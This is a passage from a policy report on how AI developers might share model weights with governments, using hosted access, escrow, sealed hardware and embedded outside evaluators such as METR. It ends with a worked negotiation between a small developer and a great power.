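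Some states may need a copy only for a limited time, for example on a ship that will be out of contact for three months. The developer can then deliver the weights on numbered drives and collect them afterwards. To check that a returned drive is clean, the developer can fill it with random data and read all of it back, which proves there is no room left for the model. This check can't detect copies on drives the developer doesn't know about. The arrangement is therefore useful with a state that intends to keep its promise and wants to avoid leaving old copies around, but it gives almost no protection against a state that doesn't.

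### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express). Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India).

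Anthropic's first choice of assessor raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm that it would pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

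METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is more independent. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. On 15 October Anthropic said six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms look like a real concession.

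Evaluators could also leak secrets, but six people pose a smaller risk than a second copy of the weights. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and that researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

But six people can't check everything. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them.

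In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

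On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). But The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

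In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people there for four months and Transluce has a six-week project, whereas Anthropic promised permanent access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the original proposal. One useful term lets Apollo report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, though Apollo can't publish the statement itself.

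A government that doubts a developer's safety claims might demand less access if evaluators like these published a report. Such a report won't help a government that wants to use the model or keep it running in an emergency. The evaluators also watch only the developer. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see what officials type into Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't see it either, so an inspector on the state's side would have to check that.

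### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements that assume a capable state, and contract details could change several of them. Developer dependence is how much the developer comes to need the state, and state dependence is the reverse.

| Arrangement | Copying | Lost leverage | Developer dependence | State dependence | Unchecked use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access in a classified cloud | Low, if the state has no administrator rights | Low | Medium; the developer invests in special staff and systems | High | Medium; lower if the developer's staff can read the logs |
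| Inspection on the developer's premises | Low for weights; inspectors remember ideas | Low | Low | Unchanged | Low during inspection; no check on later use |
| Sealed hardware | Medium; the state can attack the chips | Low while the seal holds and keys expire | Low | High if keys expire, otherwise medium | High |
| Escrow | Low before release, high after | Low before release, high after | Low | Low, if the deposit is current | Unchanged before release, high after |
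| Divided keys, added to escrow | Lower than with one key holder, until release | Lower than with one key holder, until release | Low | Medium; the holders may refuse or disagree | Unchanged before release, high after |
| Time-limited copy | High | High, if the state keeps a hidden copy | Low | Medium | High |
| Embedded evaluators | Low | Low | Low | Unchanged | Checks the developer, not the state |

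A developer should usually combine several of these arrangements. For example, hosted access with escrow lets the state use the model and protects the state against losing the service, while the developer keeps the only working copy in normal times.

### A worked negotiation

An AI developer with 400 employees is based in a country of 20 million people. A great power offers to protect the developer from foreign spies in return for the weights of every model. The developer doesn't want to refuse outright because its own government can't offer the same protection, so it sends back a draft agreement in which each side delivers a little at a time.

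The draft defines the promised protection as a list of services, such as a monthly briefing on threats and a response team within 24 hours of a reported break-in. The great power must provide these services for six months before it gets any access, and each later stage starts only if the services have continued.

For the next year, the great power uses and tests the model on servers in the developer's country, where its testers can also inspect the model. This stage covers only unclassified work, because the great power won't want to put military secrets on foreign servers. After that year, the developer installs the model in a classified data centre on the great power's territory. Cleared staff from both countries run it and must jointly approve any copying. The risk of copying rises sharply once the model is moved, so the developer should agree to the move only if the protection has been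 worth having.

The escrow agreement starts at the same time, with an agent in a third country. Five parties hold shares of the key: the developer, its government, the great power, the escrow agent and an arbitration body. Any three can release the copy if the developer goes bankrupt without a successor, or if the service stops for 30 days and the great power did not cause the stoppage. The great power can then run the model for up to 18 months while it finds a replacement.

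The remaining terms apply at every stage:

- The great power may not retrain the model without written consent for each project, and the developer does the retraining itself where it can.
- It may not pass the model to contractors, other agencies or other states, or train another model on the outputs. The same limits apply to any altered version.
- Three arbitrators in a neutral country settle disputes and can issue an emergency ruling within 14 days. The great power gives up its legal immunity for this purpose and leaves a bond with a bank there.
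- Either side can leave with 12 months' notice. The great power then deletes its copies and the escrow agent destroys the deposit, but the protection continues for two more years.

A determined great power could break any of these terms, though some would be much harder to break than others.

| Term | How the great power could break it | What the developer would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Protection first | Send useless briefings, or stop helping once it has access | It can delay the next stage, or withhold new models |
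| Hosting in the developer's country | Steal the weights, or press the home government to hand them over | If it still controls the servers, it can stop the service |
| Hosting in the classified data centre | Seize the servers and force staff to give up the keys | A claim on the bond, and its next model |
| Escrow with a divided key | Pressure two other holders, or secretly cause the stoppage | The arbitrators can block the release if they find out in time |
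| Limits on retraining and sharing | Ignore them on a secret network | Very little, unless someone reveals the breach |
| Arbitration | Refuse to take part or pay | The bond, and perhaps the state's commercial property abroad |
| Exit terms | Keep a hidden copy and end the protection | Its next model |

The New York Convention, a treaty, lets the winner of an arbitration enforce the award in more than 170 countries, but courts usually protect a foreign state's military and diplomatic property. The bond is more useful because the money is already outside the great power's control. In the earlier price example, a copy saved the state $22.5 million before it became obsolete. If the arbitrators were certain to discover a hidden copy, a bond slightly larger than that would remove the gain from keeping one. With a 50% chance of discovery, the bond would have to exceed $45 million, and with a 10%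 chance, $225 million. Few states would deposit that much, so a bond works best for breaches that are easy to see, such as seizing the servers.

Hosting the model in the developer's country is the strongest term because the great power can't break it just by ignoring the contract. It would have to steal the model or pressure another government, and either could damage its reputation. It could still refuse to sell the developer advanced chips, or bar its companies from providing cloud services, until the developer gave in. The developer's government might be able to resist this with help from other countries, but a small company could not do so alone.

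The great power's reply to the first stage also gives some indication of what it wants. If it wants only to use and test the model, it gives up little by accepting a year of hosted access, and escrow should satisfy most of its worries about continuity. If it insists on receiving the weights at signing, it may fear that the developer's government will cut it off. It may also want to retrain the model or share it without permission. The developer can learn more by offering to start the escrow agreement a year earlier, which would address the fear of being cut off without letting the great power alter the model in secret.
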